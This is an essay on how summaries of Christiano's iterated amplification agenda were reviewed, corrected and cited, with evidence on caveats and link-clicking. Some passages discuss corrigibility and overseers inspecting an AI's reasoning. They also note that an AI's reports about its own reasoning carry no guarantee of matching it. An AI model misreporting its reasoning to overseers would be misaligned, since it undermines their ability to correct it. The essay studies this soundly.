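Nguyen wrote *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* in about four weeks in the summer of 2019, with no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. Christiano read the first third to half of it in the summer of 2020 and made 18 comments. Nguyen left the original sentences unchanged, included the comments word for word beside them, and published the result that August.

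The writers had different levels of experience and the texts were different lengths, so the three summaries can't show how many errors each kind of review prevents. But Nguyen's summary shows what kinds of mistakes the original author finds.

### What Christiano's comments corrected

Some of the comments correct misreadings. Nguyen wrote that IDA tries to make a safe version of self-play methods, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Christiano replied that the agenda isn't particularly related to self-play, and that he wants to compete with all of reinforcement learning and with deep learning more broadly. AlphaGo Zero played a board game, but its cycle of search and training also works on single-player games. Nguyen could have got this idea from Cotra's post or from Christiano's own essay on AlphaGo Zero, since both use AlphaGo Zero to explain the agenda.

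Nguyen also imagined that iteration could last anywhere from seconds to millennia, and that somebody might invent a better training method in the meantime. Christiano answered that iteration happens alongside ordinary training and takes as long as that training does, "no more, no less". Nguyen seems to have pictured a finished AI that then improves itself. Christiano addressed the same picture in a later comment, responding to Nguyen's suggestion that an AI carry out the two steps. Christiano pointed out that amplify and distill are both programs that call the current model, so a developer can keep running them. Cotra's numbered models, A[0], A[1] and A[2], look rather like finished products built one after another, which may have encouraged this picture, though Nguyen doesn't say so.

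In other comments, Christiano toned down overstatements. In Nguyen's account of full success, the AI keeps improving until it is the strongest possible, or the strongest anyone will ever attain. Christiano called this too strong and suggested "the best AI that can be trained" with the available data, computation and methods. He also declined credit for arguing why repeated distillation and amplification could be so powerful, which Nguyen had given to the agenda, because he thought other people had already covered this.

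The comment on catastrophic mistakes falls between these two kinds. Nguyen wrote that IDA is meant to ensure that an AI "doesn't make catastrophic mistakes". Christiano replied that it is meant only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. An AI that tries to run a power station well but misunderstands the cooling system could still cause a disaster, and IDA isn't designed to stop that. Nguyen's opening summary does include the word "intentionally", so leaving it out here may have been loose wording. But in a later part, which Christiano didn't review, Nguyen lists a well-meaning AI that isn't competent enough as one of three ways IDA could fail. On Christiano's narrower account, such an AI would remain a danger even if IDA succeeded.

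The most interesting correction is to a claim Christiano had apparently made himself. Nguyen reported that Christiano's intuition in April 2018 was that a corrigible AI (one that keeps its user in control) is always intent aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user wants. Christiano wrote that he didn't really think this was true, "though I may well have said it". A reader asked what a corrigible AI that isn't intent aligned would look like. The reply, apparently by Christiano, gave the example of a person who wants an assistant to act alone on its best guesses and not accept corrections, perhaps so that other people can predict what it will do. If the assistant knows this and stays correctable anyway, it isn't doing what the person wants.

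A distiller who faithfully copied what the original author wrote in 2018 would have repeated the claim, whether the author had since changed his mind or had only put it badly. Someone else who knew the agenda well could have caught the mistakes about self-play and the length of iteration, but Nguyen also thanks Rohin Shah and several others for feedback, and those mistakes were still there. If the author no longer holds a view, even a perfect search of the original texts would only confirm the error.

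### Correcting in private or in public

Nguyen apologised that the inserted comments made the text harder to read. But Shah found it more useful to see Nguyen's first interpretation with Christiano's corrections than to see only the corrected version, because the misunderstandings were probably common. The LessWrong moderator who promoted the post agreed, saying that the contrast had helped them find the right interpretation more effectively than either account would have alone.

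Zhu's readers get a cleaner text, but they can't check their own understanding against the mistakes in his drafts. A reader who makes one of the same mistakes can catch it from the text only if the final wording happens to rule it out.

Printing both versions risks someone copying Nguyen's sentence without the comment beneath it, and it helps only those who read the post. In 2024, nearly four years after Christiano's comments on self-play appeared, the survey by Ji and colleagues described AlphaZero's games against itself as the amplification step. Ji and colleagues may never have seen the comments.

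### What an endorsement gives a critic

Soon after Zhu's FAQ appeared, Yudkowsky commented that he didn't want to "invest huge amounts arguing with this" until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it, or whether his own guess at where the two of them disagreed sounded plausible.

As Yudkowsky understood him, Christiano thought that current training methods with far more computing power would be basically neutral, with no bad motives of their own, and could teach an AI to be corrigible. Yudkowsky doubted both claims and briefly explained why. He thought that any optimisation powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thinking could no longer be assumed neutral. He also thought that deferring to someone else is an unnatural way for a mind to work, so training on human-labelled examples would be very unlikely to produce it.

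Someone pointed out in a reply that the post "now contains" the note about Christiano's endorsement, so Zhu evidently added it after publication, perhaps because Yudkowsky had asked.

His caution made sense, since he had worried in his earlier critique that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding. A critic who has no endorsement from the author can spend days refuting a claim and then hear that the author never held it. After an endorsement, the author has to defend the claim, explain how the critic has misread it or admit to a change of mind, and any of these advances the argument.

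It also saves the author from rejecting one wrong interpretation after another. A commenter on the FAQ thought that Yudkowsky and Christiano were making some progress, mostly because Christiano kept rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations. The commenter said this was bound to be slow, because there are probably many more wrong interpretations than right ones, and suggested that the two spend a weekend working together. Someone else replied that a private meeting might be more efficient, but nobody else would be able to follow the discussion. Zhu had already had many such conversations with Christiano, and the FAQ made the results public, but not the arguments behind them.

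The FAQ helped others besides critics. One reader later wrote that it was the first text to make the whole agenda clear to them and a major reason they eventually came to work on it.

A general endorsement still doesn't show which details the original author accepts. Christiano had reservations about "many small points", and a critic can't tell which ones. Small points of wording can mislead a careful reader, as Cotra's phrase "behaves as H would have behaved" misled Slepnev.

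The same thing may have happened with the FAQ. Zhu puts a lot of weight on inspecting the AI's thinking and punishing it for subversive thoughts. When Yudkowsky objected to checking each step of an AI's reasoning, someone, apparently Christiano, replied that Yudkowsky was responding to a misreading of the proposal. Elsewhere in the comments, the same writer explained that the overseer judges what the AI does and what it would do in hypothetical situations, and inspects its thinking only to help make that judgment. This doesn't contradict Zhu, but the emphasis is clearly different.

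Zhu also admits in two places that he is confused. In one, he is unsure in what sense HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting one another, would approve of a trained model's reasoning, and what that implies about the model's abilities. Christiano endorsed the FAQ with this confusion in it, so his endorsement gives critics no position to argue against on that question.

### Asking for corrections under the original

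Most summaries will never get the attention that Zhu's did. Shah found a method that took less work for his Alignment Newsletter, which began as a digest for colleagues and went public in April 2018. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah wrote that he knew of very few mistakes in the newsletter, but thought this was mainly because he got so little feedback. A reader commented that they would be more likely to respond to a summary if they could correct it before it went to email subscribers. Shah said this made sense.

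He later posted planned summaries and opinions as comments under the originals, including Nguyen's. The author and anyone else reading the discussion could then object before the newsletter went out. Nguyen's post appeared on 15 August 2020 and the newsletter that covered it on 19 August, which left at most four days for objections.

This kind of check might have caught Shah's 2018 sentence that Christiano's scheme had "no optimization pressure to be unaligned", which stated a goal as if it had been achieved. But it works only if the original has a comment section and the author notices the comment and cares enough to answer. A lack of reply doesn't show that the summary is accurate, because the author may not have seen it.

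Shah sometimes did more when the subject was disputed. In late 2021, he discussed his summary of a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky with Yudkowsky himself, then revised it for the newsletter. A log of the discussion is public.

Checking mattered more as the newsletter grew from 889 subscribers after a year to 2,443 by April 2021. Shah explained in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) that he was by then writing fewer summaries that only advertised an article and more that let people learn its main insights without reading it.

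Talking to authors tends to improve a distiller's opinion of their work. In 2019 Shah predicted that if he had a negative impression of a paper or agenda, there was about a 90 percent chance that he would think better of it after talking to its authors. He expected the same of any summariser, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they write down. That is a good reason to consult them, but authors also believe in their work and are practised at defending it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuasion rather than better understanding, and Shah's estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

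Christiano's comments on Nguyen's summary show less sign of this. He narrowed what the agenda is meant to prevent, described success more modestly and gave some of the credit to others. A distiller might worry more about an author whose corrections all make the work sound better.

### What review costs

One distiller reported that condensing a single post by Wentworth took about three days, of which only two to three hours were spent understanding the mathematics. The distiller sent Wentworth several drafts and had several conversations with him, which took about two hours of his time. Assuming eight-hour days, the distiller spent roughly twelve hours for every hour Wentworth spent.

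The distiller wasn't satisfied, though, because the main point now seemed fairly obvious and the explanation too long. The distiller wrote that perhaps Wentworth saw a depth in the interpretation that the distiller didn't. The summary was more accurate after the two hours, but it was still unclear whether it was worth writing. The distiller thought future efforts would be better spent on researchers who write less clearly than Wentworth, and on those too busy to write down their ideas. Those researchers probably also have the least time to review a summary.

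Two hours is a small request from one distiller, but a well-known agenda attracts many distillers. Besides hosting Cotra's post, Christiano went through several of Zhu's drafts, commented on Nguyen's text and answered questions under all kinds of posts for years. It isn't surprising that he didn't finish Nguyen's text, which is many times longer than Cotra's. At the same rate, he would have made another 18 to 36 comments on the rest, though not all of them about errors. In two of the 18 he made, he agreed with Nguyen and objected only to the wording or emphasis.

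His last comment comes just before Nguyen's explanation of AlphaGo Zero. Everything about HCH, how each step might preserve alignment, and how the agenda could fail comes after that comment. Critics had argued about these subjects most, and a wrong summary of them would do the most harm. An author who can't read everything would do better to start with the safety argument and read the introduction last.

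The unreviewed part also contains a disagreement between two summaries. Cotra described amplification as an interactive process that humans direct. Nguyen doubts in a footnote that this will last, and expects the AI system eventually to carry out both steps by itself, because otherwise competitors would overtake it. A reader asked how people could still correct such an AI while it was running, as Nguyen promises in the opening summary. Another reader suggested that people might still be able to stop the system and change its algorithm. Christiano could probably have explained what he meant in a sentence or two.

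### What an author doesn't notice

Nearly all of Christiano's comments respond to a particular sentence. In several he adds a point, such as that the safety of a well-meaning AI also depends on how people use it, but he doesn't ask for a missing topic in any of them. Christiano also published Cotra's post on his own blog, though it mentioned neither corrigibility nor security amplification. He may have thought both unnecessary in a short introduction, but a reviewer who knows the agenda by heart also fills in missing steps without noticing.

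The same omission can appear in several summaries. Rice had wondered why Cotra's post didn't stress that amplification makes training more efficient. Zhu's FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a whole, has no entry on that point. Nguyen presents distillation as the step that saves computation, and a reader, not Christiano, objected that amplification is meant to save computation too.

People who are still confused are better at finding such gaps. Zhu built his FAQ around his own confusions and other people's, which is probably why it covers so much that Cotra's post doesn't. A distiller could ask a newcomer to read a draft and explain the agenda back, then show the agenda's author both the draft and the explanation, so that the author can see what the draft led the newcomer to believe. Slepnev's questions showed what Cotra's post had led a reader to believe, but only after it was published.

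### Endorsements that age, and authority nobody gave

Zhu's note about Christiano's endorsement is undated. A reader in 2026 has to infer from the rest of the page that it describes Christiano's views in 2018, when Zhu also reported what he was "currently" focusing on. Nguyen's text was a year old when Christiano commented on it, and it introduces him as working at OpenAI. By December 2021, the podcast AXRP (2021) was describing his time there as in the past. An author's views can change after a sincere endorsement, so the endorsement needs a date, and ideally the date of the draft the author read.

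Readers also take an author's endorsement to mean more than it does. When Christiano called the FAQ a reasonable representation of his views, he wasn't claiming that those views were right or that the agenda would work. Zhu warned that people often mistake Christiano's optimism about his agenda for a belief that he has solved alignment. Approval can also be partly politeness, as in Keynes's friendly letter about Hicks's article.

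Nguyen was careful too, stating that Christiano's review didn't imply that he endorsed any part of the document. But when a reader asked in the comments where to find Christiano's current views on corrigibility, Nguyen suggested that one could "maybe assume" he endorsed the passages he hadn't commented on, at least in the part he had read. Christiano may instead have skimmed those passages or thought them not worth correcting. A reviewer could prevent this ambiguity by marking each section as read and accepted, read but not checked, or unread. Nguyen did point out in another comment that Christiano had read only as far as his last remark, in case people took the second half at face value, and then noticed that the post hadn't made this very clear.

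The authority a summary gained had little to do with how closely Christiano had reviewed it. Of the three, Cotra's post has the least evidence of review, yet Armstrong based a critique of the whole agenda on it, and Christiano opened the core of his own series with it. Zhu's FAQ was checked much more thoroughly, but it opens with a disclaimer that it isn't meant as an introduction, and recommends Cotra's post instead.

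## Do uncertainty markers, links and corrections keep readers close to the source?

A distiller who can't consult the original author can still mark which parts of a summary are uncertain, link to the original texts, and correct mistakes as they are discovered. But uncertainty markers help only if readers notice them and the next writer keeps them. Links help only if readers follow them, and corrections help only if they reach the people who use the summary.

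### A disclaimer at the top or a marker on the claim

Of the three summaries that Christiano hosted or reviewed, Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* has the most thorough general disclaimer. Under the heading "Epistemic Status", a forum convention for saying how far to trust a text, Nguyen calls the summary a best guess that "might be wrong in important ways". Nguyen also states a policy of being "wrong rather than vague" and warns that many statements will sound too confident. This approach is honest and makes disagreements easier to find, but it puts all the doubt in one place, so a single sentence copied into a paper may sound more certain than Nguyen was.

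A general disclaimer doesn't show readers which sentences to doubt, even if they remember it. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, for example, Zhu says that, unless otherwise stated, everything is his own view of Christiano's views. His markers on single claims are more useful because they show which steps are unfinished. He says the AI would learn to answer questions about its reasoning, but that there aren't "any guarantees" that the answers would match the reasoning. Elsewhere he calls it an open question how a system can become more capable without becoming misaligned.

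Cotra says at the top of her post only that it gives a high-level outline, but she marks uncertainty in several places further down. She says she hasn't explored whether training would be affordable, and writes that "we can hope" the amplified system stays aligned. She also writes that "we assume that A[0] can acquire nearly human-level capabilities through this process."

The claim that caused the most trouble was already marked as an assumption. Readers could learn from the marker that no existing form of imitation learning could produce such a model, but not that Christiano's scheme can do without one. Readers of a summary need to know both whether an idea would work and whether it is really the author's, and "we assume" helps only with the first. Rice read the post carefully and still took the assumption to be part of the agenda.

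General disclaimers are still the right place for information such as the date, the scope and, above all, the omissions. A marker has to be attached to a sentence, and Cotra's post has no sentence about corrigibility. If Cotra had noted at the top that the outline leaves out corrigibility, which Christiano relies on for safety, Armstrong would have known where to look before he wrote his first critique.

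### How readers respond to caveats

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested uncertainty markers on readers of science news. In their first experiment, 83 people read nine short stories adapted from real press releases and rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. One story reported that extra testosterone makes people worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Some versions had no caveat, some ended with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and others added a specific reason, that the task was simple and captured only part of the skill. The general caveat lowered the ratings by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19.

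Caveats made no detectable difference when other participants rated how interesting or how easy to understand the stories were. They also made no detectable difference when 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases deserved coverage. A distiller therefore has little reason to leave out a caveat for fear of boring readers. But each story had only one caveat, and a summary with a caveat in every other sentence might well be tiresome.

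In a second experiment, Bott and colleagues used words like "One caveat to the findings" to introduce irrelevant remarks, such as that testosterone also increased activity in a certain brain area. Readers still rated the researchers as less confident, by about 6 points, so they evidently reacted to the announcement of a caveat as well as to its content. A general disclaimer on a summary could likewise make the whole text seem more tentative without teaching readers that A[0] needn't be nearly human.

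Participants also gave their ratings immediately after reading each story. Bott and colleagues point out that people soon forget details and keep the gist, and that their study did not test whether the caution lasts or changes what people do. This matters for a research agenda because a student may read a summary months before writing anything based on it.

### Whether the next writer keeps the caveat

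Adams, Challenger and colleagues, in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), tested whether caveats in press releases carry over into news stories. Nine British press offices sent them 312 press releases on health research shortly before publication. For a random selection, they suggested matching the main claim to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk when the study had only observed drinkers. For others they suggested adding a separate statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, and for some they suggested both. For the control group they suggested only a trivial change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then examined the 2,257 news stories that followed.

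When a press release contained the separate statement, 20 percent of the resulting stories had one too, compared with under 1 percent when it didn't. Cautious wording in the claim itself carried over into stories more often. Of the stories about observational studies, 64 percent made a cautious main claim when the press release did, compared with 34 percent when it didn't. The cautious wording therefore added about 30 percentage points, and the separate statement about 20.

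These comparisons group press releases by their final content, which press offices partly chose, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In the randomised comparison, 15 percent of stories had the statement when Adams and colleagues had suggested one for the press release, and 10 percent when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, because press offices rejected about four in ten of the suggested statements and some releases in the other groups already had caveats. An earlier study supports the larger effect but doesn't prove it. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories, and found that the odds of a caveat in the news were almost ten times as high when the press release had one.

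Nobody seems to have run such a trial with researchers who describe one another's agendas. These researchers know the subject better than most journalists do, and their colleagues may notice their mistakes. But a researcher writing a survey, like a journalist with a press release, works quickly from somebody else's short account. If researchers kept separate caveats at the same rate as journalists, which is only a guess, a caveat would survive two retellings in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases.

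Later writers can also drop a marker that is inside the claim itself. The survey by Ji and colleagues dropped "we assume", which was in the same sentence as A[0]. Where possible, a distiller does better to write a claim that is accurate without a marker, such as "A[0] is better than people at some things and worse at others", which has no qualification to remove.

### How often people follow links

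A link lets readers check a claim without trusting the distiller. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues recorded how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out anyone who also edited. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 percent of page views (0.56 percent on desktop and 0.13 percent on mobile). Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93 percent got no clicks.

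Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, presumably because those articles hadn't answered the reader's question. If summaries work the same way, the better a distiller's summary is, the fewer of its readers will open the original.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 different Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When the results page had an AI-generated summary at the top, people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary.

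Long searches and questions bring up AI summaries more often, so the searches with summaries differed from those without. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data, controlling for the type of search and each person's habits. The gap remained, although they noted that observational data can't show what caused it.

In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid AI summaries from a random group of them. On searches that would bring up a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. Those without summaries didn't find searching any worse. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the summaries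 accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks.

AI summaries also keep some people from reaching even a secondary account, such as a Wikipedia article. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions before and after Google launched its AI summaries in the United States in May 2024. They estimate that the summaries reduced search traffic to the English articles by about 5 percent.

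Surveys make people look more diligent about following links than browsing data does. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a British study in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This doesn't contradict the browsing data, since someone who follows one link a month can truthfully say they click through.

Many of the people in these studies probably wanted a quick fact, while a student writing about iterated amplification has more reason to check the source. How often readers of forum summaries follow links appears to be unknown, but even at twenty times the rate of Wikipedia's readers, they would not click a link in about 94 percent of page views.

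A rarely used link can still be worth adding, because one reader who checks the source can tell the others, as Rice tried to do. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read Wikipedia, reports that the site's references received more than 14 million clicks in one month, even though the click rate is tiny.

### A whole blog or the exact passage

What those few readers find depends on where the link goes. Near the top of the FAQ, Zhu directs readers to Christiano's entire blog for most of Christiano's writings on the agenda, but hardly anyone will search a blog to check one sentence. After most of his answers, Zhu lists only the relevant essays, such as the five that follow his answer on whether a team of aligned AIs stays aligned. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* is more exact still. Nearly every entry ends with a link to the discussion where Dai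 thought the matter had been cleared up, so readers can judge whether it was.

An exact link lets anyone check whether the source supports a claim, though it doesn't guarantee that it does. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) split Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims and compared them with the pages the summaries cited. Those pages didn't support 11 percent of the claims. If a summary cites only a whole blog, a reader has to go through all of it to be sure that a claim isn't there.

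Links can help even if no reader clicks them, because the distiller has to find the source passage first. If Cotra had looked for a passage by Christiano to link to from "nearly human-level", she might well have found none and asked him about it.

### Corrections that people see

When a writer corrects a mistake by quietly replacing the sentence, people who read the old version don't learn that it was wrong, and an accurate quotation from it looks like a misquotation. Dated versions prevent this. In a draft of April 2026 marked as preliminary, Agarwal and Sen estimate that AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that they first posted the paper on 3 April and last revised it on 17 June, and gives the figure as 39.8 percent. Agarwal (2026) also gives the newer figure in the abstract of a July talk. A reader who finds both numbers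 can tell from the dates that the estimate changed and that neither number is a copying error.

A correction notice at the top of a page is visible to everyone who opens it, while version dates help only readers who compare versions. The notice should give the date and quote the old wording, so that writers who have already used it will recognise it. But a notice on one copy of a post doesn't appear on the others, and Cotra's post is both on Christiano's blog and in the forum series. A notice also doesn't reach people who read the post before the correction or took the claim from a survey.

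A maintained list of known confusions can correct many texts at once, including those their writers no longer update. Dai started his partly for his own use. After reading one of Christiano's clarifications, he felt strongly that Christiano had told him the same thing before, but he couldn't remember when. Someone has to keep such a list up to date, and the summaries it corrects should link to it so that readers know it exists. Dai asked readers to contribute confusions they had resolved, but one reader's comment correcting the "basically human-level" first AI was never added to the list, although Cotra's readers needed that correction.

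Christiano's correction is also only in a comment, and it is under Zhu's FAQ instead of Cotra's post. Even a comment under Cotra's post would miss many of the people who cite it. They may be using the copy on Christiano's blog, or notes they took before anyone commented, and the body of the post gives them no reason to scroll further. People who read the claim in a survey don't see the comments. Corrections in a thread mostly reach people who enjoy long discussions of the agenda, who probably need them least.

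Seeing a late correction may not be enough either. Bott and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and soon afterwards that the closet was empty. When asked about the cause, they typically still mentioned the cylinders. The caveats in the news stories had worked much better. One explanation Bott and colleagues suggest is that the caveats were part of the same text, whereas the fire experiments presented information as separate bulletins. A correction in a comment below a post is much more like a separate bulletin.

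### The sentence about A[0], rewritten

With a better marker, a link and a dated correction, Cotra's sentence could have read:

> To keep this example simple, we assume that A[0] is nearly as capable as a human, but Christiano's scheme doesn't require this, and he expects the first assistant to be better than people in some respects and worse in others. *Corrected on 1 October 2018. The earlier version didn't say that the assumption was only for the example.*

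The date is invented. The words "he expects" would link to Christiano's reply to Slepnev, not to the FAQ above it or his blog.

The marker could have prevented Rice's mistake about the first round. If it had been in the post from the start, it might also have prevented part of Slepnev's comparison with mind uploading, though the phrase "behaves as H would have behaved" would need a separate correction.

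The link could have prevented the survey's misattribution. If Ji or a colleague had followed it, they would have found Christiano saying that the first model needn't be nearly human.

The dated correction would have helped later readers. Ji or a colleague probably had the post open while writing, more than five years after it appeared. If so, a correction beside the sentence would have been on the screen, whereas Christiano's comment was on another page. Christiano also added the post to the forum series after his exchange with Slepnev, so a correction made in between would have appeared in that copy automatically.

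Ji and colleagues might have dropped the new marker too, but it is harder to overlook than "we assume", the two words they did drop. To get "near-human-level proficiency" from the new sentence, they would have had to ignore the half about Christiano expecting something else.
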